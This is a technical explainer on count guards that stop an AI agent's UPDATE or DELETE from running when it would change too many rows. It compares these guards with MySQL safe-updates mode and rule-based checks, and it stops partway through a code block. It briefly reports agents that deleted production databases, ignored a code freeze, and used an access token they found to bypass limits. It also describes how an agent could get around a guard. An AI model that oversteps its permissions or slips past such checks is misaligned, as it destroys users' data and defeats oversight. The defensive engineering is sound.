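# Counting rows before an AI agent's bulk update or delete is allowed to run

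## Why an agent can change far more rows than it meant to

A count-before-execute guard, or count guard, is code that sits between an AI agent and a database. Before a change to the data runs, the guard counts the records it would affect and refuses the change if the count is above a set limit. This check is needed because the model that writes the command has the layout of the data in its input, but usually nothing about how much data there is.

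### Tables, rows and writes

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each table has a fixed set of named columns and any number of rows, one for each record. In a shop's orders table, each row is one order, with columns for its number, date, customer and status. The schema consists of the names of the tables and columns, the type of value each column takes, and the links between tables. A table with ten rows can have the same schema as one with ten million.

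Programs read and change the rows through SQL, the standard language for databases. A SELECT statement reads rows, an UPDATE changes values in existing rows, and a DELETE removes rows. The condition after the word WHERE, called the predicate, determines which rows a statement affects. An UPDATE changes one order if its predicate matches a single order number, but an equally short statement can change half the table if its predicate matches something that half the orders have in common. A bulk write is a single UPDATE or DELETE that can change many rows.

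A transaction is a group of statements that a program can either commit together, which makes their changes permanent, or roll back, which undoes them all. While the transaction is open, the program can undo a mistaken UPDATE by rolling back. After the commit, somebody has to restore the old values from a backup or a log, if there is one. Many database connections commit every statement as soon as it succeeds, unless the program has opened a transaction first.

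Take an invented shop whose table `orders` holds 2,000,000 rows. A user asks an agent to close last week's abandoned orders, and the agent writes:

```
UPDATE orders SET status='closed' WHERE status='pending'
```

The shop's developers keep a small test database with the same schema as production, the live database that holds customers' real orders. The statement matches 40 rows in the test database, a plausible number of abandoned orders, but 180,000 in production. Its predicate omits the request's date condition and matches every pending order, whether or not it was abandoned. The SQL is still valid and names a real column and a real value. Its text is the same in the test database, where it is harmless, as in production, where it closes 9% of all the orders the shop has ever taken.

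### What reaches the model

A language model only produces text, so it needs tools to act on a database. A tool is a function written by a programmer that the model can call by giving its name and arguments. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads each result before its next step. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. With a database tool, the model writes the SQL, and the tool's own code, which the model does not control, sends it to the database.

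*BridgeScope*, a paper by Weng, Liu and colleagues for the CIDR 2026 database conference, calls the usual database toolkits on MCP servers "rudimentary". Such a toolkit has two tools: `get_schema`, which returns the structure of the tables, and `execute_sql`, which runs whatever statement the model supplies. An agent can learn from the schema that `orders` has a column named `status`, but not that 180,000 rows hold the value 'pending', and it may have to guess that 'pending' is a value at all. To reduce the guessing, the paper's own toolkit includes a tool that returns the stored values closest to a keyword. A model looking for women's clothing then writes `category = "women"` instead of "women's wear", which the column doesn't contain. This makes the predicate more likely to match some rows, but the agent can't tell from the tool's output how many, because the values come without counts.

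Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) say in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* that agents write to databases "often purely based on the schema". Showing the model all the data is impractical for a large table. Weng and colleagues estimated that passing a housing table of 20,000 rows and ten columns through the model once would take 750,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that rate, the invented `orders` table would need about 75 million. Agents with the two standard tools finished none of the 30 tasks that required the whole housing table, because the rows used up the space for the model's input. On a random sample of 20 rows, they finished all 30.

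Developers therefore trim what the model gets. *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns questions into queries for the PostgreSQL database. It collects the table names, the column names and a few sample rows from each table, and the model writes a query from these. If the query fails or returns no rows, the model tries again with the error message and, by default, at most 3 result rows. The user's side receives up to 50. The pipeline counts a query as a success if it runs without error and returns at least one row, and doesn't consult the model about it again, even if the result has fifty thousand rows. The pipeline can only read data, so it can't produce a bulk write, but it shows how little of a table a model may have seen when writing SQL for it.

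A tool can trim a result and still report its full size. Google's *Advanced tool interception for RMI ADK agents*, a guide for developers whose agents query road-traffic data, has example code that cuts a large result to a short sample and adds the total number of rows. An agent that previewed its pending orders in production through such a tool would see the total of 180,000 next to the sample. If the tool left out the total, previews in the test database and in production would look alike, because each would show only a handful of pending orders.

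The agent could find out how many rows a write will change by first running `SELECT COUNT(*)` with the same predicate, which `execute_sql` accepts like any other query. Some agents do check the rows before they write. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that learn over many tasks, includes a run in which the agent had to raise the pay of certain security staff by 15%. It computed the average hourly rate, selected the rows that met the conditions, and then ran the UPDATE with the same predicate. The preview wasn't part of the task. The agent used up the three rounds the benchmark allows per task without submitting a final answer, so the run counted as a failure. That is partly an artefact of the tight limit, but a preview still takes an extra step, and developers generally want agents that finish in few steps.

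The same benchmark, LifelongAgentBench, shows that an agent may not learn how many rows it changed, even after the write. Databases report how many rows a statement changed (the "affected rows"), but a tool can leave that count out of what it returns to the agent. In LifelongAgentBench, every successful INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE returns an empty list. One task is to delete all entries with a maintenance status of 0 from an equipment table. The agent gets the table's name and column headers, sends the DELETE, and receives `[]`. It would get the same result whether the statement had deleted no rows or 180,000.

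Tools that report the number of affected rows do so only after the write has run. The agent can still undo the write if a transaction is open, but with the generic toolkit one usually isn't. Weng and colleagues tested agents on a benchmark that includes 150 tasks that modify data. Agents with only `get_schema` and `execute_sql` rarely started a transaction, while agents with separate tools to begin, commit and roll back started one in nearly every case. The second toolkit also came with a prompt that encouraged transactions, which may explain part of the difference, and the models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 4, are now old. With the default set-up, though, the invented shop's agent would probably send its UPDATE, the connection would commit it, and any row count would come back after 180,000 orders had already been closed.

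### Has it happened?

In accounts of the best-known database accidents involving agents, the agent destroyed data wholesale rather than running a statement whose predicate matched too many rows. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes one such accident. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of customer data in a test of Replit's coding agent, and the AI Incident Database includes a case in which an agent's repair command dropped all 22 tables of a live database.

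The sources gathered contain no well-documented incident in which a single UPDATE or DELETE ran as written and changed far more rows than anyone intended. The closest is a news item, *Developer's AI Agent Deletes 25,000 Documents From the Wrong Database*. Documents are roughly equivalent to rows in databases that don't use tables. According to the item, the agent was told to clean up test data before a launch, had the right credentials on file, and cleaned up a different database. The account is second-hand and does not name the developer, so it is more a lead than evidence.

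This lack of public reports is weak evidence that such accidents are rare. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from a company that sells data-security software, advertises 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved, and some of those may be overbroad writes. Overbroad writes are also likely to be under-reported because they are harder to notice than a deleted database, which stops the application. If an agent wrongly changes the status of 180,000 orders, the application keeps running, and the first sign may be a customer asking where a parcel is. For now, the case for a count guard rests on the mechanism described above, because nobody can tell from public incidents how often it would have helped.

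### What the guard does

Suppose the example shop adds a count guard to its `execute_sql` tool and sets the threshold, the most rows a statement can affect without review, at 1,000. The agent calls the tool with the same UPDATE as before.

1. The tool's code receives the statement as text and holds it back. It recognises an UPDATE, so the guard applies. A SELECT would go straight through.
2. The guard obtains the number of rows that the statement would touch. The most direct way is to put the write's own predicate into a counting query, `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status='pending'`. In production the answer is 180,000. (A database can also predict the number from stored statistics, which is cheaper and rougher.)
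3. The guard compares the number with the threshold: 180,000 against 1,000.
4. The number is over the threshold, so the tool never sends the UPDATE. It returns a refusal to the agent. Had the number been 1,000 or less, the tool would have run the statement and returned the result as usual.

In the test database, the count is 40 and the UPDATE runs. The outcome differs between the two databases because the guard's decision depends on how many rows match. A rule that only required a WHERE clause would allow the statement in both, since the statement has one.

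A refusal that includes the count also gives the agent information it lacked. The model can compare "180,000 rows" with a request about one week's abandoned orders, then add a date to the predicate or go back to the user. But a new predicate that is still wrong will pass if it matches 900 rows, because the guard only compares the row count with a limit and doesn't check whether those are the rows the user meant.

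### Why the check belongs in the tool

A limit written into the agent's instructions, such as never changing more than 1,000 rows without asking, is easier to add, but it works only if the model applies the rule at the right moment, writes a correct counting query, uses a step to run it, reads the result and acts on it. If any of these fails, the write goes ahead.

Kalumin and Deshpande ran a small experiment that comes close to this choice. They took six rules that a university's data should obey but its database did not enforce, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. For each rule they described one concrete insert or update and asked two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, to write the SQL five times each. When the prompt left the rules out, none of the 60 answers contained any check. When it listed all six, 55 of the 60 did. Forty of those made the write conditional,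 so that a violation changes zero rows and raises no error, and the caller has to inspect the affected rows to find out that nothing happened. An agent behind a tool that returns `[]` would never find out. The other 15 checked first and raised an error on a violation, but most used a form that can fail when two programs write at the same moment. Of the remaining five answers, four had no check and one was empty.

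These rules were about valid data, most of the writes affected a single row, and the two researchers read the generated SQL without measuring any damage. The result therefore doesn't give a failure rate for an instruction about row counts. But it makes it hard to believe that a sentence in a prompt would produce the same correct check every time. A safety limit needs that consistency, and a few lines of ordinary code provide it.

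An agent can also disobey its instructions. The Replit agent in the Fortune report made its changes during a declared "code and action freeze". Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Ijaz takes the same position. His pipeline sets its connection to read-only in the database driver, so PostgreSQL rejects an UPDATE no matter what the model writes, and he rates this above guardrails in the prompt alone. The agent framework in Google's guide has a natural place for a count guard, because it lets developers register a function that runs after the model has chosen a tool and before the tool executes. At that point the statement exists but has not changed any rows.

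The prompt can still spare the agent pointless attempts. Weng and colleagues labelled each table in the schema output with what the current user may do to it, and gave the model only the tools those permissions allowed. On tasks the user wasn't permitted to carry out, agents gave up sooner and used 30% to 82% fewer tokens. The researchers still kept a check inside the tools, because a model may invent permissions or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in its input. A row limit could work the same way, with the tool's description stating the limit and its code enforcing it.

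Kalumin and Deshpande prefer to enforce rules in the database itself, because it outlasts the programs that use it. They also accept a standard layer in front of the database, provided that all writes go through it. A count guard needs the same condition. According to The Indian Express, the agent at PocketOS found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it for the deletion. If the invented shop's agent can open a command line and connect to the database with a password from a configuration file, it can run an UPDATE without going through `execute_sql`, and the guard there won't count the rows.

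## Rules that look only at the form of the statement

People made accidental bulk writes before AI agents existed. For example, someone at a database prompt can type DELETE, forget the WHERE clause and empty a table. The usual protection is a form rule, which checks the text or structure of a statement without looking at the data. MySQL has had one for over twenty years, and some newer tools for agents also use form rules.

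### MySQL's safe-updates mode

MySQL comes with a command-line program, `mysql`, in which people type SQL. The option `--safe-updates` starts it in safe-updates mode. The option has a second name, `--i-am-a-dummy`. Both names appear in MySQL's *manual News*, the change list for the 3.23 series from around 2000, and Singh (2017), in *MySQL, –i-am-a-dummy!*, traces them to version 3.23.11. According to MySQL's current manual, the program in this mode sends the server one extra statement when it connects:

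```
SET sql_safe_updates=1, sql_select_limit=1000, max_join_size=1000000;
```

`sql_safe_updates` is a session variable, a setting that applies only to the current connection. When it is on, the server refuses an UPDATE or DELETE that has neither a condition on a key nor a LIMIT. A key, or index, is a lookup structure on one or more columns that lets the database find matching rows without reading the whole table. A LIMIT clause caps the number of rows the statement can change.

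The other two variables apply to reads. `sql_select_limit` cuts the result of a SELECT to 1,000 rows unless the statement has its own LIMIT. `max_join_size` stops a SELECT over several tables if the server estimates it would examine more than 1,000,000 combinations of rows. So the mode has numerical limits for reads, where a mistake mostly wastes time, but only an on/off switch for writes.

Debian's copy of *select_safe.result*, the expected output from MySQL 8.0's tests, shows which writes MySQL allows. The test table has a key on column `a` but not on column `b`.

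| Condition in the UPDATE or DELETE | Result |
|---|---|
| none | error |
| `WHERE a=1` | runs |
| `WHERE b="test"` | error |
| `WHERE a+0=1` | error |
| none, but `LIMIT 1` | runs |
| `WHERE b="test" LIMIT 1` | runs |

The table holds at most two rows during these tests, so its size doesn't cause the errors. The condition `a+0=1` matches the same row as `a=1`, but the arithmetic prevents the server from using the key to look up the value.

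The mode therefore goes a little beyond the text of the statement. MySQL's *Bug #91080 sql_safe_updates behaves inconsistently between delete and select* includes the server code behind the refusal. That code checks whether the optimizer, the part of the database that plans how to find the rows, has a usable key, and whether the statement has a LIMIT. It doesn't compare the number of matching rows with any threshold.

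This makes some refusals hard to predict. The manual's example is a text column with a key and the condition `WHERE c1 = 2222`. The server has to convert the text to numbers for the comparison, so it may not use the key, and in that case the statement fails. In MySQL's *Bug #99865 Server don' delete roqs because of safe_mode* (2020), the server also refused a user's DELETE that selected rows by their primary key (the key that identifies each row) through a nested query.

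The mode also allows some very broad writes. Singh points out that it blocks `WHERE 1`, which is true for every row, but accepts `WHERE ID > 0`, which normally covers the whole table too. He suggests the second form to people who do want to update every row. Typing it gives a person a chance to reconsider, but an agent receives the refusal as another error message in its loop. The error text includes "a table without a WHERE that uses a KEY column", so a model trying to fix the error could easily add `WHERE id > 0` and resend the write.

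An agent's tool usually connects through a programming library rather than the `mysql` program, so the tool's own code must send the SET statement that turns on safe-updates mode. It must do this on every new connection, because session settings are lost when a connection drops. The tool must also block `SET sql_safe_updates=0`, because an agent that can run any SQL could otherwise turn the mode off.

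### The same rule in tools for agents

Some developers avoid the problem by blocking every write. *AgentNLQ* (2026), a system that turns questions into SQL, blocks nine types of statement, including INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and DROP. This suits an agent that only answers questions, but the agent in the hypothetical shop has to close orders.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a framework that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of rules before the call runs. A language model drafts the rules from policy documents and tool descriptions, and people correct them. One rule set is for Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, and six of its 41 rules concern databases. Two of them amount to this:

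```
query contains "DELETE"  =>  query contains "WHERE"
query contains "UPDATE"  =>  query contains "WHERE"
```

Another rule bans `DROP TABLE`, `DROP DATABASE` and `TRUNCATE`, which remove a table, a database, and all the rows of a table, respectively. The remaining three require the agent to list the tables before it runs queries, and to look up a table's columns before it uses the insert or update tools. An agent can follow all six rules without knowing how many rows the table holds.

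The framework does allow numerical limits. One of its rules for server clusters caps the number of running copies of a program at 500. The framework can check this cap because the agent passes the number to the tool as an argument, whereas an SQL statement doesn't contain the number of rows it will change. The framework can also require an earlier call with a particular result. For example, its airline rules let the agent cancel a reservation only after a check has confirmed that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. The published rules don't include a row-count check, but a developer could in principle write one the same way, by requiring a counting query with the same predicate to run before each UPDATE and return a number under the threshold.

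He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with each of four models, and no agent broke a rule under the framework. This is weak evidence of how much damage the WHERE rules prevent, because the Toolathlon tasks in the experiment were about terminals, files and documents, and the researchers give no separate result for the database rules. The measure also counts only broken rules, and a write whose predicate is too broad breaks neither of the two WHERE rules.

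### Matching text and parsing it

"Contains" in these rules is a substring test, so the letters WHERE can stand anywhere in the query. Four invented statements show what goes wrong:

```
DELETE FROM orders /* WHERE did these come from? */
UPDATE orders SET note='ask WHERE to deliver'
UPDATE orders SET discount=(SELECT rate FROM discounts WHERE code='SPRING')
SELECT MAX(DELETED_AT) FROM orders
```

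The DELETE and the two UPDATEs affect every order in the table, but all three pass because the word WHERE appears in a comment, a stored value and a nested query. The SELECT changes nothing, but the rule blocks it because the column name `DELETED_AT` contains DELETE and the statement has no WHERE. A text match also has to ignore case, because `delete from orders` is valid SQL too. The two rules as printed don't do this, although a server-cluster rule in the same list converts a name to lower case before comparing it.

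Developers can add more patterns to a list of forbidden ones and clean up a statement's text before comparing it with the list. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) published a simple and a stronger version of such a list with *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, and included the known ways around both.

A parser avoids these particular errors by using SQL's grammar to turn the statement into a tree. For the shop's UPDATE, the tree has one branch for the table `orders`, one for the new value of `status`, and one for the predicate, which splits into a column, an equals sign and a value. The form rule then requires the UPDATE itself to have a predicate branch. The word WHERE in a comment or a stored value doesn't create one, and the WHERE of a nested query belongs to that query.

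*GRID* (2026) applies the parser earlier, while the model is still writing. At each step, it restricts the model to continuations that the grammar and the user's role permit, so the model can't produce a DELETE for a read-only role. The same method could make WHERE compulsory after DELETE. It requires control over how the model picks each token, which developers who use a model through a company's API often don't have.

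Parsing takes more work than text matching because every database product has its own dialect of SQL. *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (2026) proposes using a language model to split a statement into its parts, then checking that no characters are missing or out of order. If a part keeps failing the checks, it stays in the parse tree as an unanalysed block. A safety rule should refuse any statement that contains such a block.

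Some current pipelines don't use a full parser. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) describes a light checker that looks at the first keyword, whether a SELECT has a FROM, and whether brackets and quotation marks balance. Its purpose is to reject broken queries, and these checks catch many of them. It would be a poor basis for a write guard because the first keyword doesn't always show the statement's type. In several databases, for example, a DELETE can begin with WITH.

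Even a full parser can read a statement differently from the database that runs it. MySQL executes the contents of comments that start with `/*!`, a feature for hiding MySQL-specific code from other database products. A guard whose parser drops all comments would find no statement in `/*! DELETE FROM orders */`, but the server would delete every row in `orders`. MySQL's manual warns that the `mysql` program's parser also differs from the server's. The program always treats double-quoted text as a string, but with one setting the server treats it as a name, such as a column name. A guard therefore needs a parser for the exact database it protects, with the same settings.

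### Two statements that the rule gets wrong

Suppose the invented shop has such a parser and requires a WHERE clause in every UPDATE and DELETE. The agent's UPDATE has one, so it passes the check and closes all 180,000 pending orders.

The shop could also ban conditions that are true for every row, such as `1=1` or `id > 0`, but that wouldn't block `status='pending'`. This condition has the same form as `status='disputed'`, which might match three orders. The number of rows each one matches depends on the data, so even a stricter rule about form can't distinguish them.

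MySQL's safe-updates mode might stop the statement, but for a reason unrelated to the mistake. If `status` has no key, the server rejects the UPDATE both in production and in the test database, where it would change only 40 rows. If a developer later adds a key on `status` to speed up a page that lists pending orders, the server allows the statement as long as the optimizer can use that key.

Form rules also block statements that should run. Suppose the shop has a table `settings` with five rows, one for each country it sells to. A user asks the agent to turn on free shipping everywhere, and the agent writes `UPDATE settings SET free_shipping=1`. The statement has no WHERE clause because the request covers every row, so the WHERE rule and MySQL's mode both block it. The agent can get past both by adding `WHERE id > 0`, but the statement still changes the same five rows, so blocking it only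 adds a step.

The table below compares the checks on four statements in production. The results apply when `id` is the primary key of both database tables, its values are above zero, and the count guard uses the threshold of 1,000 from the earlier example.

| Statement | Rows | WHERE rule | MySQL safe-updates | Count guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close one order, `WHERE id=81734` | 1 | allows | allows | allows |
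| Turn on free shipping, no WHERE | 5 | refuses | refuses | allows |
| Close orders, `WHERE status='pending'` | 180,000 | allows | depends on a key | refuses |
| Close orders, `WHERE id > 0` | 2,000,000 | allows | allows | refuses |

### Where a form rule is still useful

A form rule takes almost no time to run. He and colleagues found the time for their checks negligible compared with the model's response time on the airline tasks where they measured it. A rule on the text or the parsed statement sends no query to the database, so it works even if the tool has no permission to read the table. It is easy to test because it gives the same answer in the test database as in production, and that answer doesn't change when other users change the data.

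A rule based on the statement's form also covers commands that a count guard for UPDATE and DELETE doesn't handle. `DROP TABLE` and `TRUNCATE` have no predicate to put into a counting query, but a tool can refuse them by type. This matters because the best-known accidents with agents were wholesale deletions.

A tool that can count the affected rows doesn't need a separate rule for a missing WHERE clause. Without one, the statement affects every row in the table, so a row limit can allow a write to the five rows of `settings` and block a write to the 2,000,000 rows of `orders`. If the count fails or takes too long, refusing every write without a WHERE clause is a reasonable fallback, though it doesn't stop writes whose WHERE clause matches too many rows.

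A count guard still needs the parser, because it has to extract the table and the predicate from the agent's statement to build its counting query. In the spring discount example above, a guard that searched the text for WHERE would find `code='SPRING'`, which is a condition on the `discounts` table. The counting query would fail if `orders` has no `code` column and count the wrong rows if it does, while the UPDATE itself would change all 2,000,000 orders.

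## Counting the matching rows exactly

To build its counting query, the guard keeps the part of the write that selects rows and drops the part that changes them.

### Turning a write into a count

Programs often send SQL with placeholders and pass the values separately, as bound parameters, so that the database never runs a value as code. The invented shop's agent might send this statement with the parameters 'closed' and 'pending':

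```
UPDATE orders SET status = ? WHERE status = ?
```

The guard then works as follows.

1. It parses the text, and refuses it if the parser finds more than one statement or a part it can't analyse.
2. It takes out the target table, `orders`, and the predicate, `status = ?`.
3. It works out which parameters belong to the predicate. Here that is only 'pending', because 'closed' belongs to the SET clause, which the count drops.
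4. It runs `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status = ?` with 'pending', and gets 180,000 in production.
5. It compares the count with the threshold as before, and refuses. A write that passes goes to the database in its original form, with both parameters.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If the agent tries to set the pending orders to 'archived', a status that no order has yet, a guard that passes the update's first parameter to the counting query counts the archived orders instead of the pending ones, finds none, and lets the write through.

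In pseudocode, the part of the tool that handles updates and deletes looks like this:

```
guarded_write(sql, params):
    stmt = parse(sql)
    if stmt is not a single UPDATE or DELETE:
        return refuse("cannot count this statement")
    query, values = count_query(stmt, params)
    n = run_read_only(query, values, timeout = 5 seconds)
    if n is unknown:
        return refuse("the count failed or timed out")
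    if n > 1000:
        return refuse(n + " rows match, the limit is 1000")
    return run(sql, params)
```

The counting query runs in a read-only transaction, in which the database rejects any change. Even a SELECT needs this protection, because a PostgreSQL statement can start with a WITH clause that contains a DELETE. Without it, a guard that copied the clause into its counting query would delete the rows while counting them. The PostgreSQL MCP server described on Socket's *sw-postgres-mcp* package page guards against such hidden writes by sending ordinary reads through a database role that has no permission to write.

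A tool can avoid parsing SQL by not accepting it. Glama's *delete-data*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, shows the code of a tool that takes a table name and a list of columns with the values they must have. The tool builds the WHERE clause from that list and uses the same clause and parameters first in a count and then in the DELETE, so the two can't have different conditions. If more than 100 rows match, it returns an error with the count.

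However, the agent can express far fewer conditions this way. The tool supports equality, lists of values, missing values and text patterns, all joined by AND. It can't express a date range, which the shop's request about last week's orders needs. The agent can also skip the count by setting an argument called `confirm_delete`. The steps in Glama's *update-data* for the same server's update tool don't include a count.

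### When there is no number

PerSQL, a service that hosts SQLite databases for AI agents, offers the count as a separate call. In the procedure that PerSQL's *Propose / apply* documents, the agent first passes a statement to `propose`. The server validates it with EXPLAIN, a command that shows the database's plan for a statement without running it. The agent gets back the plan, a row number and a single-use token, and the write runs only when somebody hands the token to `apply`. The source of the row number depends on the shape of the statement:

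| Statement | Source of the row number |
|---|---|
| `UPDATE … WHERE x` | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM t WHERE x` |
| `DELETE FROM t WHERE x` | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM t WHERE x` |
| `INSERT … VALUES (…), (…)` | the number of rows listed in the statement |
| `INSERT … SELECT` and other shapes | none: the field is null |

Despite its name, the `estimatedAffectedRows` field holds an exact count for the first two shapes, correct at the moment of the call. In one example from the documentation, a DELETE of old events would remove 248,912 rows. `apply` still works for statements that don't get a count.

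The `propose` call doesn't refuse a write for its size. The developer's code has to do that, and the sample in PerSQL's *Guard agent writes with propose* shows how a missing number can get through. It rejects the write if this condition is true and applies it otherwise:

```
plan.estimatedAffectedRows! > 1
```

The exclamation mark only makes the TypeScript compiler assume a value exists. When the program runs, a null stays null, and in JavaScript `null > 1` is false. The sample's own UPDATE always gets a number, so the condition works there. But if a developer reused it for arbitrary SQL, it would let through an `INSERT … SELECT` of two million rows while blocking an UPDATE of two. The code has to test for null first.

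The guard can count the rows for an `INSERT … SELECT` by wrapping its SELECT in `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (…) AS s`. An INSERT can do damage, because in SQLite and PostgreSQL the clause `ON CONFLICT DO UPDATE` lets it overwrite existing rows that have the same key. An agent could use this to overwrite all 180,000 pending orders with changed copies.

When a guard can't count the affected rows, allowing the write, as PerSQL does, makes sense if a person reads the plan before approving it, because the null shows that there is no preview. Refusing every unfamiliar shape also blocks legitimate work, and developers tend to switch off guards that get in their way. But if only code or the agent itself reads the result, refusing is the better default, because allowing the write removes protection from exactly those statements the guard can't analyse. An agent often rephrases refused SQL and tries again,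 so it may eventually produce a shape that the guard doesn't count. A refusal is usually a minor obstacle, because the agent can restate most such writes as a plain UPDATE or DELETE with a subquery in its predicate.

Two servers for PostgreSQL choose the stricter option in similar situations. The *pgops-mcp* server on PyPI asks the user to confirm a dangerous write. If the user's program can't show such a prompt, the server falls back to a confirmation token for that exact statement, "never to 'allowed'". The server on Socket's page has a tool for schema changes, which have no row count. It reports 0 affected rows, which would pass any threshold, so it ignores the threshold and sends every schema change to a person for approval. If the developer has turned off the approval page, it refuses the change.

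As a possible backstop, PerSQL lets an administrator require approval for all writes to tables whose names match a pattern, or forbid those writes, according to its *SDK reference*. That covers statements without a number, but it also stops an agent from changing a single row without approval. The ready-made agent tools listed in the same reference include a general `sql_query` tool alongside the propose and apply tools, so a developer who wants a count before every write has to leave `sql_query` out or restrict it to reading.

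### Previews and row limits in Postgres Scout

Postgres Scout is an MCP server with 38 tools for PostgreSQL. Its README for version 1.0.3, on Socket's *postgres-scout-mcp* page, lists `previewUpdate` and `previewDelete`, which show what a write would change. It also lists `safeUpdate` and `safeDelete`, which perform the write and have a dry-run mode, a row limit and protection against an empty WHERE clause. The limit is called `maxRows`, according to *safeUpdate*, an entry in PolicyLayer's catalogue of agent tools. The write tools are available only if the developer starts the server in read-write mode.

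Another copy of the README, in Glama's *Postgres Scout MCP*, has sample calls in which the agent passes `previewUpdate` the table and the predicate text as separate arguments, so the server doesn't need to find them in a longer statement. The server still needs to check the predicate because an agent could put a second statement there, as in the README's example of a blocked predicate, `1=1; DROP TABLE users --`.

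Neither copy specifies how the tools obtain their row numbers. `safeUpdate` might run a count first, or it might run the UPDATE inside a transaction and roll it back if it changed too many rows. A developer can find out by calling `safeUpdate` on a test table with PostgreSQL's statement log turned on, which records the SQL that the server sends. The sample call passes no `maxRows`, so there is presumably a default, and a test can show whether the agent can raise it.

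An agent may not need these tools, because the general `executeQuery` tool also accepts writes in read-write mode. The README lists no limit on how many rows those writes can change. The `MAX_RESULT_ROWS` setting applies to rows a query returns.

### Joins

An UPDATE can use other tables to decide which rows to change. Suppose the shop stops selling certain products and a user asks the agent to close the orders that contain them. Each order has one row per product in a table `order_items`, and the agent writes:

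```
UPDATE orders SET status='closed' FROM order_items i
WHERE i.order_id = orders.id AND i.discontinued
```

The database joins the two tables by pairing each order with each of its matching items. If 600 orders each contain three discontinued products, there are 1,800 pairs. According to PostgreSQL's *UPDATE* manual page, the database uses only one of the pairs to update a given row, so the statement changes 600 rows. A guard that copies the FROM and WHERE clauses into a `SELECT COUNT(*)` gets 1,800 and refuses the write, even though 600 is under the threshold.

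The guard should therefore count distinct orders, with `COUNT(DISTINCT orders.id)`. It can also move the second table into a subquery:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM order_items i
  WHERE i.order_id = orders.id AND i.discontinued)
```

The EXISTS version counts each order at most once, works for tables without a primary key, and lets the database stop checking an order's items after the first match. It is also faster if the agent makes the common mistake of leaving out `i.order_id = orders.id`. Without that condition, the join version pairs every order with every discontinued item. With 2,000,000 orders and 50,000 such items, that makes 100 billion pairs, and counting the distinct orders among them could take hours. The EXISTS version needs to find only one discontinued item to establish that all the orders match.

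If a target row matches several rows in the join, PostgreSQL doesn't guarantee which of them supplies the new values, so its manual recommends subqueries as safer than joins. Subqueries also make the matching rows easier to count, because `WHERE id IN (SELECT …)` can't duplicate rows of the target table.

The guard has to copy some smaller parts of the statement too. If the agent writes `UPDATE orders AS o`, the rest of the statement refers to the table as `o`, so the counting query must use the same alias. PostgreSQL tables can have child tables, and an UPDATE of the parent also changes matching rows in the children unless the agent writes `UPDATE ONLY`, in which case the counting query needs `ONLY` as well. If a MySQL UPDATE has a `LIMIT`, the guard should cap its count at the same number.

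### Matched rows and changed rows

A row can match the predicate and already have the new value. Say a user asks the agent to close all orders from 2019. There are 50,000, and all but 300 are already closed. The predicate on the date matches all 50,000, but the update changes the status of only 300.

If an update matches 50,000 rows but changes the values in only 300, PostgreSQL reports 50,000 affected rows because it includes the unchanged ones, while MySQL by default reports 300. A developer who compares the guard's count of matching rows with the affected-row count afterwards will therefore see a mismatch in MySQL even when the update has worked correctly.

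The number of matched rows is the better number for the guard. PostgreSQL writes a new version of every matched row, even if no value differs, and runs the table's triggers (code that the database executes on each change). A trigger might set a "last modified" time on all 50,000 orders or send 50,000 e-mails. A trigger can also suppress a row's update, in which case PostgreSQL reports fewer rows than matched, so the number of matched rows is an upper limit on the rows updated in the target table.

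The agent can lower the count by adding `AND status <> 'closed'` to the predicate. If no status is NULL, the count drops to 300 and the write passes. The guard could add this condition automatically when the SET clause assigns a fixed value, but then it would run a different statement from the one it received.

### Row-level security

Some databases have a feature called row-level security, which lets an administrator attach conditions to a table so that different users see different rows. In the invented shop, staff in each country might see only their own country's orders. When one of them runs `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders`, the database adds the country condition without showing it.

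A count is valid only for the account that ran it. Suppose the tool counts under a restricted account that can read only 700 of the pending orders, but runs the UPDATE under an administrator's account, which is exempt from the hidden condition. The guard compares 700 with the limit of 1,000 and allows the write, which changes 180,000 rows. If the accounts are swapped, the guard refuses a write that would have changed only 700 rows.

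This can easily happen, because running the count under a separate read-only account looks like good practice. Running it in a read-only transaction under the writing account gives the same protection and counts the right rows. The hidden condition may also depend on a session setting, such as the current customer's number, so the count has to use the same connection as the write or one with identical settings. The server on Socket's page has separate accounts for reading and writing, and it gets the row numbers for its writes under the writing account.

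If the count and the UPDATE run under the same account, PostgreSQL applies the row-level security conditions for reading to both, provided the UPDATE has a WHERE clause. It also applies any conditions for updating to the UPDATE, so the count can be too high but not too low.

Permissions can also stop a count from running. In PostgreSQL, an UPDATE needs read permission only on the columns that its predicate or new values use. An account without any read permission can therefore run `UPDATE orders SET status='closed'`, but the corresponding count fails. The guard then has no count to check and should refuse the update.

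### What the count costs

Without an index on `status`, the count has to read all of `orders` and test each row. PostgreSQL's manual illustrates this with a table of 10,000 rows and a condition that 7,000 of them meet. The scan still visits all 10,000, and testing the condition adds a little work.

The README on Glama's page has an example with a table about the size of the shop's. A query for one customer's orders scans two million rows in roughly 2,500 milliseconds, and an index would cut this to about 5 milliseconds. These figures come from a sample conversation, so they only give an order of magnitude. Scanning a real table with wide rows on a busy server can take much longer.

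The write has to find the same rows, though, and without an index it also reads the whole table. Counting first roughly doubles the searching, but the second search is often faster because the data is still in memory. For a large write, making the changes usually takes longer than finding the rows. The count adds the most time, proportionally, to small writes with no index, such as when the database reads two million rows twice to change three.

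### Stopping at 1,001

To decide whether to refuse, the guard only needs to know whether more than 1,000 rows match. A bounded count stops as soon as it has found one more than the threshold:

```
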